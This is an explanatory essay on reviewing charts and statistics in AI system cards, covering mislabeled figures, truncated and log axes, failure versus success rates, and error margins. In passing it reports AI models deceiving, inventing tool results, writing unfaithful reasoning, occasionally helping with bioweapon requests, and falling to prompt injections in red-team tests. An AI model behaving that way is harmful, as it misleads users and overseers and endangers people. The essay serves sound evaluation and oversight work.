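According to the changelog of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in the sections on the coding tests FrontierCode and CursorBench, and on AutomationBench, which it lists among its tests of professional work. It also corrected its description of a figure on how Mythos 5's opinions held up under extended pressure, and changed the reported effort level at which Fable 5 did best in a simulated vending machine business from "max" to "high".

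Measuring the bars would not have exposed any of these errors, because a bar with the wrong name can still have the right height and number. A reviewer has to compare the name on the figure with the one in the surrounding text or in another table that gives the same score. The changelog shows that someone noticed the errors, but not who it was or whether the report of them came from outside the company.

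The two names were easy to confuse because they refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for the general public, and Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners without some of them. Their scores are broadly similar when the safeguards aren't triggered, so the mix-up would hardly have changed a reader's view of either on a coding benchmark.

### Motive and consequences

Some chart errors hurt the company that published them. The wrong label on the deception slide tripled GPT-5's apparent deception rate at its own launch, and Anthropic's captions made its newest model look like the least honest one in the comparison. No company would choose to make such errors, which suggests that staff assemble these documents in a hurry, without a final check of each figure against the text. The software repair slide gives more reason to suspect dishonesty, because it made GPT-5's closest rival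 look no better than a much weaker model.

These few cases can't show whether developers' errors favor them overall. Errors against a developer's interest may be easier to spot, because an 80 percent dishonesty rate for a new model surprises people more than a result that makes a model seem a little safer than it is. A report of a single fault only needs to record the mismatch, such as a label of 50.0 on a bar drawn at about 16, when the table gives 0.17.

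The errors also differ in their consequences. The software repair slide exaggerated GPT-5's lead but had no bearing on whether the model was safe to release. The error on the deception slide was more relevant to safety. In its system card, OpenAI concludes that GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on all four deception tests. If the slide's figure of 50.0 percent had been correct, GPT-5 would have been more deceptive than o3 on one of them. The card had the correct figure, so its conclusion stands.

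The Mythos Preview captions would have been the most damaging if true. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far "by essentially all available measures", a claim it could hardly have kept if the model had invented tool results or missing context in more than eight out of ten such requests. Anthropic would probably still have withheld the model from the public, because that decision rested largely on the model's hacking ability.

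None of the three Fable 5 corrections affected a safety conclusion, but the same mistake in the card's cybersecurity section could have. Anthropic reports there that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards route such requests to that older model. Labeling Mythos 5's bar as Fable 5 would make the safeguards seem to have failed, and the reverse error would lead readers to badly underestimate what the model can do once someone removes the safeguards.

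## Checking the axes

A bar chart can mislead even when every bar matches its label, because whoever draws it chooses where the axis starts and stops and how the numbers are spaced. To check those choices, a reviewer reads the tick labels, works out how much the axis enlarges or shrinks a difference and, for charts that inform decisions, redraws them over a different range.

### The lie factor

Tufte's lie factor is the size of an effect in the drawing divided by its size in the data, with both measured as relative changes:

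lie factor = (change in drawn size ÷ first drawn size) ÷ (change in value ÷ first value)

A lie factor of 1 means a faithful drawing. Above 1 the chart exaggerates the effect, and below 1 it understates it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 87.6 percent for Opus 4.7 and 88.6 percent for Opus 4.8. It lists them in a table, but suppose a designer drew them as bars on an axis that started at 85.

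1. In the data, the score rose by 1.0 from 87.6, a gain of 1.1 percent.
2. In the drawing, the bars would be 2.6 and 3.6 units tall, so the second would be 38 percent taller than the first.
3. Dividing the drawn gain by the real one (38.5 by 1.14, before rounding) gives a lie factor of about 34.

The second score cancels out of the formula, so a reviewer can calculate the lie factor from the first score and the tick label where the axis starts. If the first score is v and the axis starts at b, the lie factor is v ÷ (v − b), which here is 87.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 33.7. The lie factor rises faster as b gets closer to v. It would be 2.3 if the axis started at 50 and 11.5 if it started at 80.

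*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart in which one bar is six times as tall as the other, although the tax rate it represents is only 13 percent higher. That is a lie factor of about 38, so the imaginary coding chart would be nearly as distorted.

A weakness of the lie factor is that it depends on what the designer chose to measure. Opus 4.7 failed 12.4 percent of the coding tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 11.4 percent, so failures fell by 8 percent while successes rose by 1.1 percent. Both figures are correct, and a chart of either could have a lie factor of 1.

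### How readers respond to truncated axes

Experiments suggest that most people don't correct for a truncated axis, at least with bar charts, though they could in principle do so by reading the tick labels. *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) compared ratings of distorted and accurate charts and found that people rated differences as larger when the bars did not start at zero.

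*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that truncated bar graphs misled 83.5 percent of participants across five studies. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about truncation. Graph literacy did not predict how strongly a person was affected, and even doctoral students in quantitative fields were susceptible.

Correll and his coauthors ran three small online experiments to find out what might weaken the effect. In the first, 40 people rated the differences in 48 charts on a scale from 1 to 5. The first and last values differed by 12.5 or 25 percent, and the axis started at 0, 25 or 50 percent. Moving the start from 0 to 25 percent raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Participants rated line charts and bar charts similarly at every starting point.

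The second experiment, with 32 people, tested two ways of drawing attention to the truncation: a visible break in the axis and bars, and a gradient that made the bars fade out at the bottom. The researchers found no significant difference between these designs and ordinary truncated bars. However, the p-value was 0.05, at the usual cutoff, and an experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

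In the third experiment, 25 people had to enter the values of the first and last bars before they rated the change. They estimated the change about equally well wherever the axis started, but still rated it as more severe when the axis was truncated. So printing the exact score on each bar, as OpenAI did at the GPT-5 launch, may do little to correct the impression the bars give.

*Misleading graphs in context* reports weaker effects from an experiment that showed a representative sample of Americans line graphs, each with a story attached. The story affected their judgments more than the axis did. Truncation changed their estimates of percentages, but that effect disappeared once the analysis included graph literacy.

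This conflicts with what Yang and colleagues found about graph literacy. One possible reason is that they studied bar charts, although Correll and colleagues found no difference between bar and line charts. Context is a more likely explanation for the weaker effect on judgments, because Correll's charts had no real subject and people had little except the picture to judge by. Readers of a system card have plenty of context, including the developer's own account of each result, so the axis may influence them less than it influenced Correll's participants. Someone who sees only the chart, perhaps reposted on social media, has about as little context as those participants had.

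The harm from truncating an axis also depends on what the reader is trying to judge. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, asked people to compare or estimate differences between pairs of bars. Truncation had little or no effect when people judged the gap in points, but they judged percentage change much worse if truncation had reversed which pair appeared to have changed more.

Two results from the Opus 4.8 card show how such a reversal could happen. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the score on the 256K breadth-first search version of GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long documents, rose from 76.9 to 85.9. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the software repair test, rose from 64.3 to 69.2. GraphWalks had the larger gain both in points (9.0 against 4.9) and in percentage terms (12 percent against 8 percent). But on an axis starting at 60, the Opus 4.8 bar would be about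 one and a half times as tall as the Opus 4.7 bar for GraphWalks, and more than twice as tall for SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Pro gain starts to look larger once the axis starts above about 49, according to Long and Kay's formula.

If a reviewer finds a chart like this, the best remedy is to redraw it. *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues) tested four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated vertical axes. All four helped, but showing people an accurate version of the chart worked best.

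### Where zero is the wrong place to start

Truncating an axis exaggerates differences, but writers disagree about whether every axis should start at zero. Huff wanted this for all charts of positive values, while most later writers allowed exceptions. Correll and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the chart represents numbers and what the reader wants to learn from it.

Alberto Cairo, who writes about charts for general readers, usually advises a zero baseline when height or length represents the number, as in a bar chart. He thinks a line chart can start closer to the data because it uses position and angle instead. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach people to spot misleading statistics, take a similar view. Tufte recommended that charts of change over time use a baseline that shows the data. The journalist Chad Skelton disagreed and would start most line charts at zero, except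 when zero is arbitrary or starting there would hide a small but important change.

Both exceptions apply to a global temperature chart that the magazine *National Review* tweeted. The chart followed Huff's rule by starting its axis at 0 degrees Fahrenheit, which made the warming trend look flat.

In Correll's first experiment, truncation exaggerated differences about equally in bar and line charts, which weakens the argument for treating the two differently. Truncated bars do, however, break Tufte's rule of proportion. *Introducing hat graphs* proposes a design without full-length bars, so the designer can choose an axis range that makes large effects look large and small ones look small. For psychology experiments, it recommends a range of about 1.5 standard deviations.

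Safety testing has no comparable convention for what counts as a large effect. A developer could supply one by stating in advance the smallest difference that would change its conclusion, then choosing an axis that makes that difference easy to see. For a similar reason, Correll and his coauthors reject a simple division into honest and dishonest charts. They argue that designers always influence how important a difference looks, and that no rule about starting the axis at zero relieves them of responsibility for that choice.

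Some scores in system cards don't have a meaningful zero. GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1890 and GPT-5.5 had 1769. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, this implies that Opus 4.8 would win 66.7 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Bars starting at zero would differ in height by only 7 percent. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce that difference to 4 percent without changing the expected win rate. The reviewer should ask for the win rate here, since a different baseline wouldn't make the bars more meaningful.

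### Success rates and failure rates

The zero rule causes more trouble near 100 percent, where many safety scores lie. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reported how often its response did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 97.98 percent through the API, the interface software developers use, with no system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). It was 99.17 percent on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, with the default system prompt.

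On a 200-pixel-tall axis running from 0 to 100, those two bars would differ by about two pixels, which is no more than a reviewer's likely measuring error. But the model gave harmful responses 2.4 times as often without the system prompt, at a rate of 2.02 percent compared with 0.83 percent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because Anthropic reported margins of error of only 0.11 and 0.07 percentage points.

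Both figures describe the same model, so the comparison doesn't measure progress from one model to the next. The comparison matters most to companies that build products on the API, since they need to supply their own instructions or accept a higher failure rate. Anthropic ran these tests before adding other safeguards such as real-time monitoring, so finished products may have lower failure rates.

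Plotting the safe-response rate instead of the failure rate also affects how large the difference between two models looks. On claude.ai, the failure rate fell by more than 60 percent from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the same change looks small as a rise in the safe-response rate from 97.78 to 99.17 percent. Anthropic described the improvement on the API as "over half a point", but could have said just as accurately that harmful responses fell by about a fifth.

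Failure rates can also mislead when they are close to zero. On claude.ai, the harmless-response rate for child safety requests was 99.93 percent for Opus 4.7 and 99.99 percent for Opus 4.8. For suicide and self-harm requests that might indicate risk, it was 99.99 percent for Opus 4.7 and 99.94 percent for Opus 4.8. A chart of failure rates would make Opus 4.8 look seven times safer on child safety and six times more dangerous on suicide and self-harm. The printed margins of error overlap in both cases, so neither ratio is good evidence of a real change.

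A chart should usually show the rate of the harmful event, such as how often a model fails to refuse when it is supposed to, or how often it succeeds in breaking into a computer. The axis should start at zero and end a little above the highest value, unless readers need to see how close the rate is to 100 percent.

| What the test measures | Rate to chart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | Failure rate | Each failure can cause harm, and small differences near 100 percent can mean many more failures |
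| Success at a dangerous task | Success rate | Each success is the event that the developer fears |
| Events so rare that a few cases change the ratio | Both, with the number of cases | The ratio alone makes chance variation look important |
| Reliability at single steps of a long task | Both, with the result for the whole task | Small differences in reliability multiply over many steps |

The last row matters for AI agents, which may have to complete many steps in sequence. If a dangerous task takes 50 steps, and each has an independent 98 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Raising the rate for each step to 99 percent raises the overall chance to about 61 percent. Bars for 98 and 99 percent would look almost identical on an axis that starts at zero, which would hide this difference.

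The choice between plotting success rates and failure rates matters much less near the middle of the scale. If a success rate rises from 50 to 55 percent, successes grow by 10 percent and failures shrink by 10 percent, so either chart gives a similar impression. A reviewer can save time by calculating the other rate only when a decision chart has scores below about 10 percent or above about 90 percent. These cutoffs are rules of thumb, but they cover the cases in which the two rates give very different impressions.

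### Which distortion to look for

An axis can exaggerate a difference or hide one, and either can help the developer, so the reviewer has to know what the developer claims before deciding which distortion to look for.

Anthropic's summary of the hacking tests in the Opus 4.8 card says that the model with safeguards is comparable to Opus 4.7, and that Opus 4.8 is substantially behind Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. If a single chart showed all three models, a wide axis range would make both gaps look smaller, which would make the first claim look stronger and the second weaker. The reviewer would need to redraw the chart separately for each comparison.

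| Claim | Distortion to look for | Useful redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is safer than the last one | An exaggerated improvement | The harmful-event rate, with the axis starting at zero |
| The new model is no more dangerous than the last one | A hidden increase | A narrower range, with the uncertainty shown |
| The new model is well behind a more dangerous one | An exaggerated gap | The full range of the scale |
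| Safeguards remove the extra risk | A hidden remainder | The harmful-event rate with safeguards, on an axis that fits it |

Redrawing the developer's chart shows whether the conclusion still seems reasonable when the axis no longer favors it. The new chart doesn't have to replace the original. If a gap looks alarming on a narrow axis and trivial on a wide one, the reviewer has to ask how many extra harmful events it represents, because neither chart settles whether the gap matters.

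Charting software often picks the axis range automatically. A full scale from 0 to 100 would make it hard to see that a model's score on a dangerous ability had tripled from 1 to 3 percent, though a designer may choose that scale because it seems the most honest option.

### Axes in the behavioral audit

Anthropic's automated behavioral audit is a useful example because the company chose the axis ranges for dozens of measures and disclosed part of what it did. For each model, an AI investigator ran about 2,600 sessions of simulated conversations and tasks. A separate AI judge then scored the model's behavior on measures such as deception, reckless use of tools and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic charted the average scores in six groups.

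In the captions for all six groups, Anthropic warned that the vertical axis "is truncated below the maximum score of 10 in many cases". It also used arrows to mark whether a higher or lower score was better, where one direction clearly was. The warning is about the top of the axis, whereas most complaints about truncation are about the bottom. Cutting off the top doesn't change the ratio between two bars, so it doesn't affect the lie factor, but it does make the gap between them larger. A difference of 0.2 points fills 2 percent of an axis that runs from 0 to 10, and 10 percent of one that runs from 0 to 2.

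*Misleading Visualizations in Social and Personality Psychology* (Chiacchia, 2021) examined graphs of rating scales and classed them as misleading if they didn't show the full scale. 62 percent of the graphs were misleading by this standard, and their axes left out almost half of the range on average. Many of Anthropic's panels would also be classed as misleading.

For the audit, though, a full scale could be worse. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10, and a model scores a perfect 1 in all but 26 of its 2,600 sessions. In those 26, or 1 percent of the total, it does something extremely harmful and scores 10. Its average would be 1.09, about 1 percent of the way up the full scale, so the model would look harmless. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 still occasionally complied with extreme requests, including some for help with biological weapons. An axis that ends well below 10 makes rare but serious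 behavior easier to see.

The disclosure could still be more useful. Anthropic wrote "in many cases" without specifying which panels it cut or where, so readers have to check the tick labels on every panel. If two neighboring panels end at different scores, bars of equal height can stand for very different behavior. Correll's second experiment also suggests that readers may not adjust their impression even when a chart makes the truncation obvious, and a line in a caption is easier to miss than a broken bar. A small inset showing the full scale or a table of the averages would help.

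Readers also need to know which score means the behavior was absent. Anthropic wrote that "visibly-unfaithful thinking", in which a model's private reasoning gives a misleading picture of its answer, fell by more than half from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. If the lowest possible score were 1, a fall from 1.4 to 1.15 would cut the average by 18 percent but the amount above the minimum by more than 60 percent. A reviewer would have to measure the bars from the score for no unfaithful thinking to compare them with the claim.

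Anthropic also used Petri, a public testing tool, to compare its models with other companies' models. The caption for that figure doesn't mention truncation, which may mean the axis shows the full scale, but the reviewer should check the tick labels. Anthropic concluded from these results that Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly accessible model on nearly all the measures, so the reviewer should check whether the axis exaggerates its lead.

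### Log scales

On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. This makes it easier to compare quantities that differ by factors of ten or a hundred, such as the computing power used to train different models. It also changes what a straight line means, which is especially important in charts of capability over time.

According to an AI-generated summary, a Reddit post accused Anthropic of hiding a jump in capability in the Opus 4.8 card by plotting safety metrics on a log scale. The post was probably about a chart of SWE-bench Pro scores, which measure ordinary coding ability, not safety. Anthropic plotted the pass rate against the average number of output tokens a model used per task, at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the caption, the token axis uses a log scale.

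If that is the right chart, the complaint is mistaken. Changing the token axis from a log scale to a linear one moves the points horizontally but doesn't change their heights. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 percent, so the vertical gap is 4.9 percentage points on either scale. Anthropic also highlighted the improvement in the caption, writing that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matched the best performance of Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz, who discussed the same chart, described the card's benchmark numbers as going "modestly up", with a few substantial gains.

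A log scale can make a large increase in token use look small. On a log axis from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 takes up 15 percent of the width, the same as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000. On a linear axis from zero to 100,000, the larger doubling would take up half the width and the smaller one 1 percent.

A log scale can hide diminishing returns. If a model scores 60, 62, 64 and 66 percent when it uses 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, the points form a straight line on a log scale, as if each extra token raised the score by the same amount. But the first two-point gain took 5,000 more tokens, and the last took 20,000 more. Someone deciding how much to spend on the model might want a linear axis, while someone comparing models across a wide range of token counts might prefer the log scale.

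A log scale on the vertical axis would have been a better reason to complain. On that scale, a rise from 40 to 80 percent covers the same distance as a rise from 1 to 2 percent, so a large jump in a dangerous ability could look small. A log scale also helps show rare failures, because it makes rates of 2.02 and 0.83 percent easy to tell apart.

Bars are a poor choice on a log scale because the scale never reaches zero, so the designer has to start them at an arbitrary value. If the axis starts at 0.1 percent, the bar for 2.02 percent is 42 percent taller than the bar for 0.83 percent. If it starts at 0.5 percent, the 2.02 percent bar is almost three times as tall as the other. Dots avoid this problem because readers judge them by position.

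In the coding chart, how large the gap between the models looks depends on the range of the pass-rate axis. A gap of 4.9 points fills about 5 percent of the height on an axis from 0 to 100, and about 20 percent on an axis from 50 to 75.

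## Checking the chart type, the unit counted and the error bars

A chart with accurate bars and a sensible axis can still be the wrong type for its data, count the wrong unit, or show a difference that chance could easily have produced. To check for these faults, a reviewer needs to know what each mark represents and how many tests it is based on.

### Matching the chart to the data

In 1984 the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked the visual judgments that charts require of readers, starting with the most accurate:

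1. Position on a common scale
2. Position on matching scales that don't line up, as in separate panels
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and color saturation

If a release decision depends on whether attacks succeed more often against a new model than against the old one, dots or bars on a shared axis show this best. A grid of colored cells is a poor choice because readers have to compare shades. The grid can still help readers spot which of fifty tests went badly, especially if each cell includes its number.

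An encoding is also inappropriate if it implies a structure that the data don't have. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of faithful and misleading charts to test AI models that read images, and included two types of this mismatch. One uses a continuous form, such as a line, for separate categories, which can suggest a trend where there is none. The other uses a form meant for categories, such as bars, for a continuous quantity, which can hide gradual change.

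A line joining the scores of several AI models is an example of the first mismatch. There is no model halfway between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the slope between them has no meaning. Listing the models in a different order could turn a steady rise into a zigzag. Dots would show the same scores without the false trend.

A line chart is appropriate when the horizontal axis shows a quantity. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude models against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. It measured how likely an attacker was to succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A line for each model would suit these results, because values between those points, such as 50 attempts, are also meaningful.

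The second mismatch can occur when a developer gives each release its own bar and spaces the bars evenly. Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.8 51 days after the one for Mythos Preview, and the one for Claude Fable 5 12 days after that. Evenly spaced bars would make those two gaps look equal, so a reader couldn't judge how fast scores were rising.

### Radar charts and second axes

A radar chart places each measure on its own spoke and joins a model's scores into a closed shape. Readers tend to compare the areas of the shapes, but the area depends on the order of the spokes. For n evenly spaced spokes with scores r₁ to rₙ, the area is:

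area = ½ × sin(360° ÷ n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

The area of the shape on a radar chart depends on the order of the measures, because it is proportional to the sum of the products of adjacent scores. Suppose a model scores 10 on three measures and 2 on three others. The sum is 248 if the three high scores are next to each other and 120 if high and low scores alternate, so the same results can produce a shape about twice as large. Doubling every score also quadruples the area, and if a high score is good on some spokes and bad on others, the area doesn't measure safety. Plotting each measure as a row of dots avoids all three problems.

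A chart with two vertical axes lets the designer decide how closely two unrelated scales seem to match, which Mahbub and colleagues warn can create a false impression of correlation. Safe responses on claude.ai rose from 97.78 to 99.17 percent with Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found that refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.34 to 0.49 percent.

Someone could plot the safe responses on a left axis from 97 to 100 and the needless refusals on a right axis from 0 to 1. The safety gain would then fill 46 percent of the chart's height and the rise in refusals only 15 percent, which would make the rise look trivial. If the right axis ran from 0.3 to 0.5, the rise in refusals would fill 75 percent and look larger than the safety gain. Two panels with separate titles would at least stop readers from comparing the slopes.

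### Averages of scores from an AI judge

Average scores from an AI judge, like those in Anthropic's behavioral audit, can mislead whatever axis the chart uses. A scale from 1 to 10 ranks sessions by severity, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as serious as the step from 9 to 10. An average treats the steps as equal, so it rises by the same amount whether nine sessions go from 1 to 2 or one session goes from 1 to 10. If the scores measure help with weapons, the second change would be much more dangerous. A better chart would show the share of sessions at or above a stated score, or how many sessions received each score.

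The judge can also change between reports. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic said it had switched to a newer model to grade several safety tests, and warned that scores for older models might differ from those it had published before. A reviewer who copies scores from two system cards into one chart could mistake a stricter judge for a worse model. Running more sessions doesn't remove this error, and ordinary error bars don't include it.

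### Attempts, scenarios and conversations

The unit counted can change a result more than the choice of chart. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injections while using a web browser, running the model ten times in each of 129 environments prepared by professional attackers. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8 percent of environments.

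Both figures are correct, and together they show that the attacks worked far better in some environments than in others. If every attempt had the same independent 31.5 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 98 percent of the environments (1 − 0.685^10). Instead, every attempt failed in 48 of the 129 environments. In the other 81, about half of the attempts succeeded, assuming each environment had the same number of attempts.

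The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The table gives results from the same test, again with extended thinking on and safeguards off.

| Model | Successful attacks, % of scenarios | Successful attacks, % of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 31.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 78.3 | 40.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0 | 50.7 |

Sonnet 4.6 looks slightly safer than Opus 4.7 when counted by scenarios and clearly less safe when counted by attempts. Attackers succeeded at least once in slightly fewer environments with Sonnet 4.6, but in those environments a larger share of their attempts worked. A developer could truthfully present either model as safer by publishing only one column.

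Which unit to use depends on the safety question:

| Safety question | Unit to count |
|---|---|
| How likely is one hidden instruction to work on an agent that reads it? | Attempts in which the agent saw the instruction |
| Can a persistent attacker get in eventually? | Scenarios with at least one success, for a stated number of attempts |
| Does the model behave well throughout a long exchange? | Whole conversations |
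| How many customers are likely to be harmed? | Real sessions, including how often they encounter an attack |

Laboratory tests alone can't answer the last question, because the answer depends on how common attacks are. Even the success rate per attempt can mislead when attackers choose how often to try. In a one-week contest that Gray Swan ran for Anthropic, the success rate was the share of all submitted attempts that succeeded. Each attacker could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, but could keep submitting failed ones. Many persistent beginners would therefore lower the rate and make the models look safer.

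Results can differ especially widely between single replies and whole conversations. Without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer to 99.05 percent of single requests that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 58 percent. Counting conversations instead of replies explains only part of the gap. If each reply had an independent 99.05 percent chance of being harmless, about 91 percent of ten-reply conversations would contain no harmful reply. The long conversations must also have been harder, or the standard for an appropriate response stricter, so a chart shouldn't present the two rates as results of one test.

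### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. A different sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a success rate p, written as a fraction, on n independent tasks, the formulas are:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

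95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. With four times as many tasks, the interval would be half as wide. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new samples, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true rate.

An unlabeled "±" could mean a standard error or a 95 percent interval. In the table for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reported a rate of 58 percent with an unlabeled margin of "± 14%". All seven rates in that table are even numbers, as they would be if each model had 50 conversations. For 50 conversations, 1.96 standard errors is about 14 points, so the margin is probably a 95 percent interval.

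Even when the intervals are correct, checking whether they overlap is a poor way to compare two models. In long conversations testing child safety without a system prompt, the rate of appropriate behavior rose from 83 percent (± 6) for Opus 4.7 to 91 percent (± 4) for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described this as an improvement "within the margin of error", and the two ranges do overlap. But if both are 95 percent margins and the results are independent, the margin for the difference is √(6² + 4²), or 7.2 points. The 8-point rise is slightly larger, although rounding makes it a borderline case.

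Here the shortcut may have understated how much Anthropic's own model improved. A developer who used the same shortcut to argue that a dangerous ability had not increased could miss a real increase.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the reviewer should ask for a paired comparison. Some tasks are hard for both models and others are easy for both, so much of the variation cancels out when testers subtract one model's score from the other's on each task. Miller gives this formula, where A and B are the models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across tasks:

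paired standard error = √(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)

Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 3 points. Without pairing the results by task, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about 8.3 points. If the models' results across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the margin to 5.9 points, so a gap of 7 points would be significant only in the paired analysis. The developer already has the results for each task, so the paired analysis takes almost no extra work. Outsiders usually can't do it because system cards mostly give totals.

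Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally dangerous. Miller calculates, under assumptions he considers reasonable, that a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Many tests of dangerous abilities are far smaller. If a developer claims that the risk hasn't increased, the reviewer should look at the top of the interval for the difference and ask whether an increase that large would matter.

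### When tasks are related

The basic standard error formula assumes that tasks are independent. Ten questions about one passage, or ten attacks in one environment, give less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

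Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when school math problems share templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The usual 95 percent intervals were almost the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

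The effect is smaller when tasks from the same source have less in common. Qiu found that drawing 40 software repair tasks from two code repositories, rather than at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. A standard approximation for the widening factor is √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ measures how alike those tasks are.

In the browser test, treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points around the 31.5 percent success rate. But the attacks failed every time in 48 of the 129 environments. Even if the other 81 were all equally vulnerable, ρ would be about 0.27 and the margin about 4.7 points. If some of the 81 were easier to attack than others, the margin would be wider still. The number of environments therefore belongs in the caption along with the number of attempts.

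Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu found that with ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that contained the true score 85 percent of the time, which is much better than 51 percent but still short of 95.

### Fourteen test cases

The usual interval also fails on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

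The Opus 4.8 card has two problems with error margins. The harmless-response rate for child safety on claude.ai is 99.99 percent "± 0.02%", a range that extends past 100 percent. The same table lists Opus 4.7's refusal rate for harmless requests through the API as 0.00 percent, with no margin.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which behaves better at the extremes. With z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the Wilson interval is:

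center = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)

Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection during computer use on 14 test cases, with 200 attempts at each. With thinking and safeguards on, at least one attempt succeeded in 57.1 percent of cases against Opus 4.8 and 14.3 percent against Opus 4.7. The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are, because they are 8 and 2 cases out of 14, and each case moves the rate by 7.1 points.

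For 8 of 14, p is 0.571 and z² ÷ n is 0.274. The center is 55.6 percent and the half-width is 23.0 points. The table compares the two methods and also includes the browser test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards on and thinking off.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 14 cases | 31% to 83% | 33% to 79% |
| 2 of 14 cases | −4% to 33% | 4% to 40% |
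| 0 of 129 environments | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.9% |

Zero observed successes, as in the last row, doesn't mean zero risk. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which environments the testers included. The attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledged that the test might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

The Wilson intervals for the two models in the 14-case test overlap slightly, but that doesn't settle the comparison, because both models faced the same cases. An exact McNemar test suits this design. It ignores the cases with the same outcome for both models and asks whether the remaining cases favor one model more than coin flips would. The totals allow three possibilities:

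| Attack succeeded only against Opus 4.8 | Attack succeeded only against Opus 4.7 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cases | 0 cases | 0.031 |
| 7 cases | 1 case | 0.070 |
| 8 cases | 2 cases | 0.109 |

In the first row, all six differing cases go the same way, which would happen with six coin flips about 3 percent of the time (2 × 0.5^6). The difference would be significant at the usual 5 percent level in that row but not in the other two. The card gives only the totals, so a reader would need the 14 pairs of results to tell which row applies.

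Anthropic wrote in the card's summary that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but that safeguards closed the gap in practice. The browser test supports this, since attacks with safeguards on succeeded in fewer scenarios against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7. The computer use test's 14 cases are too few to measure the remaining gap well, but they give no reason to think it had closed.

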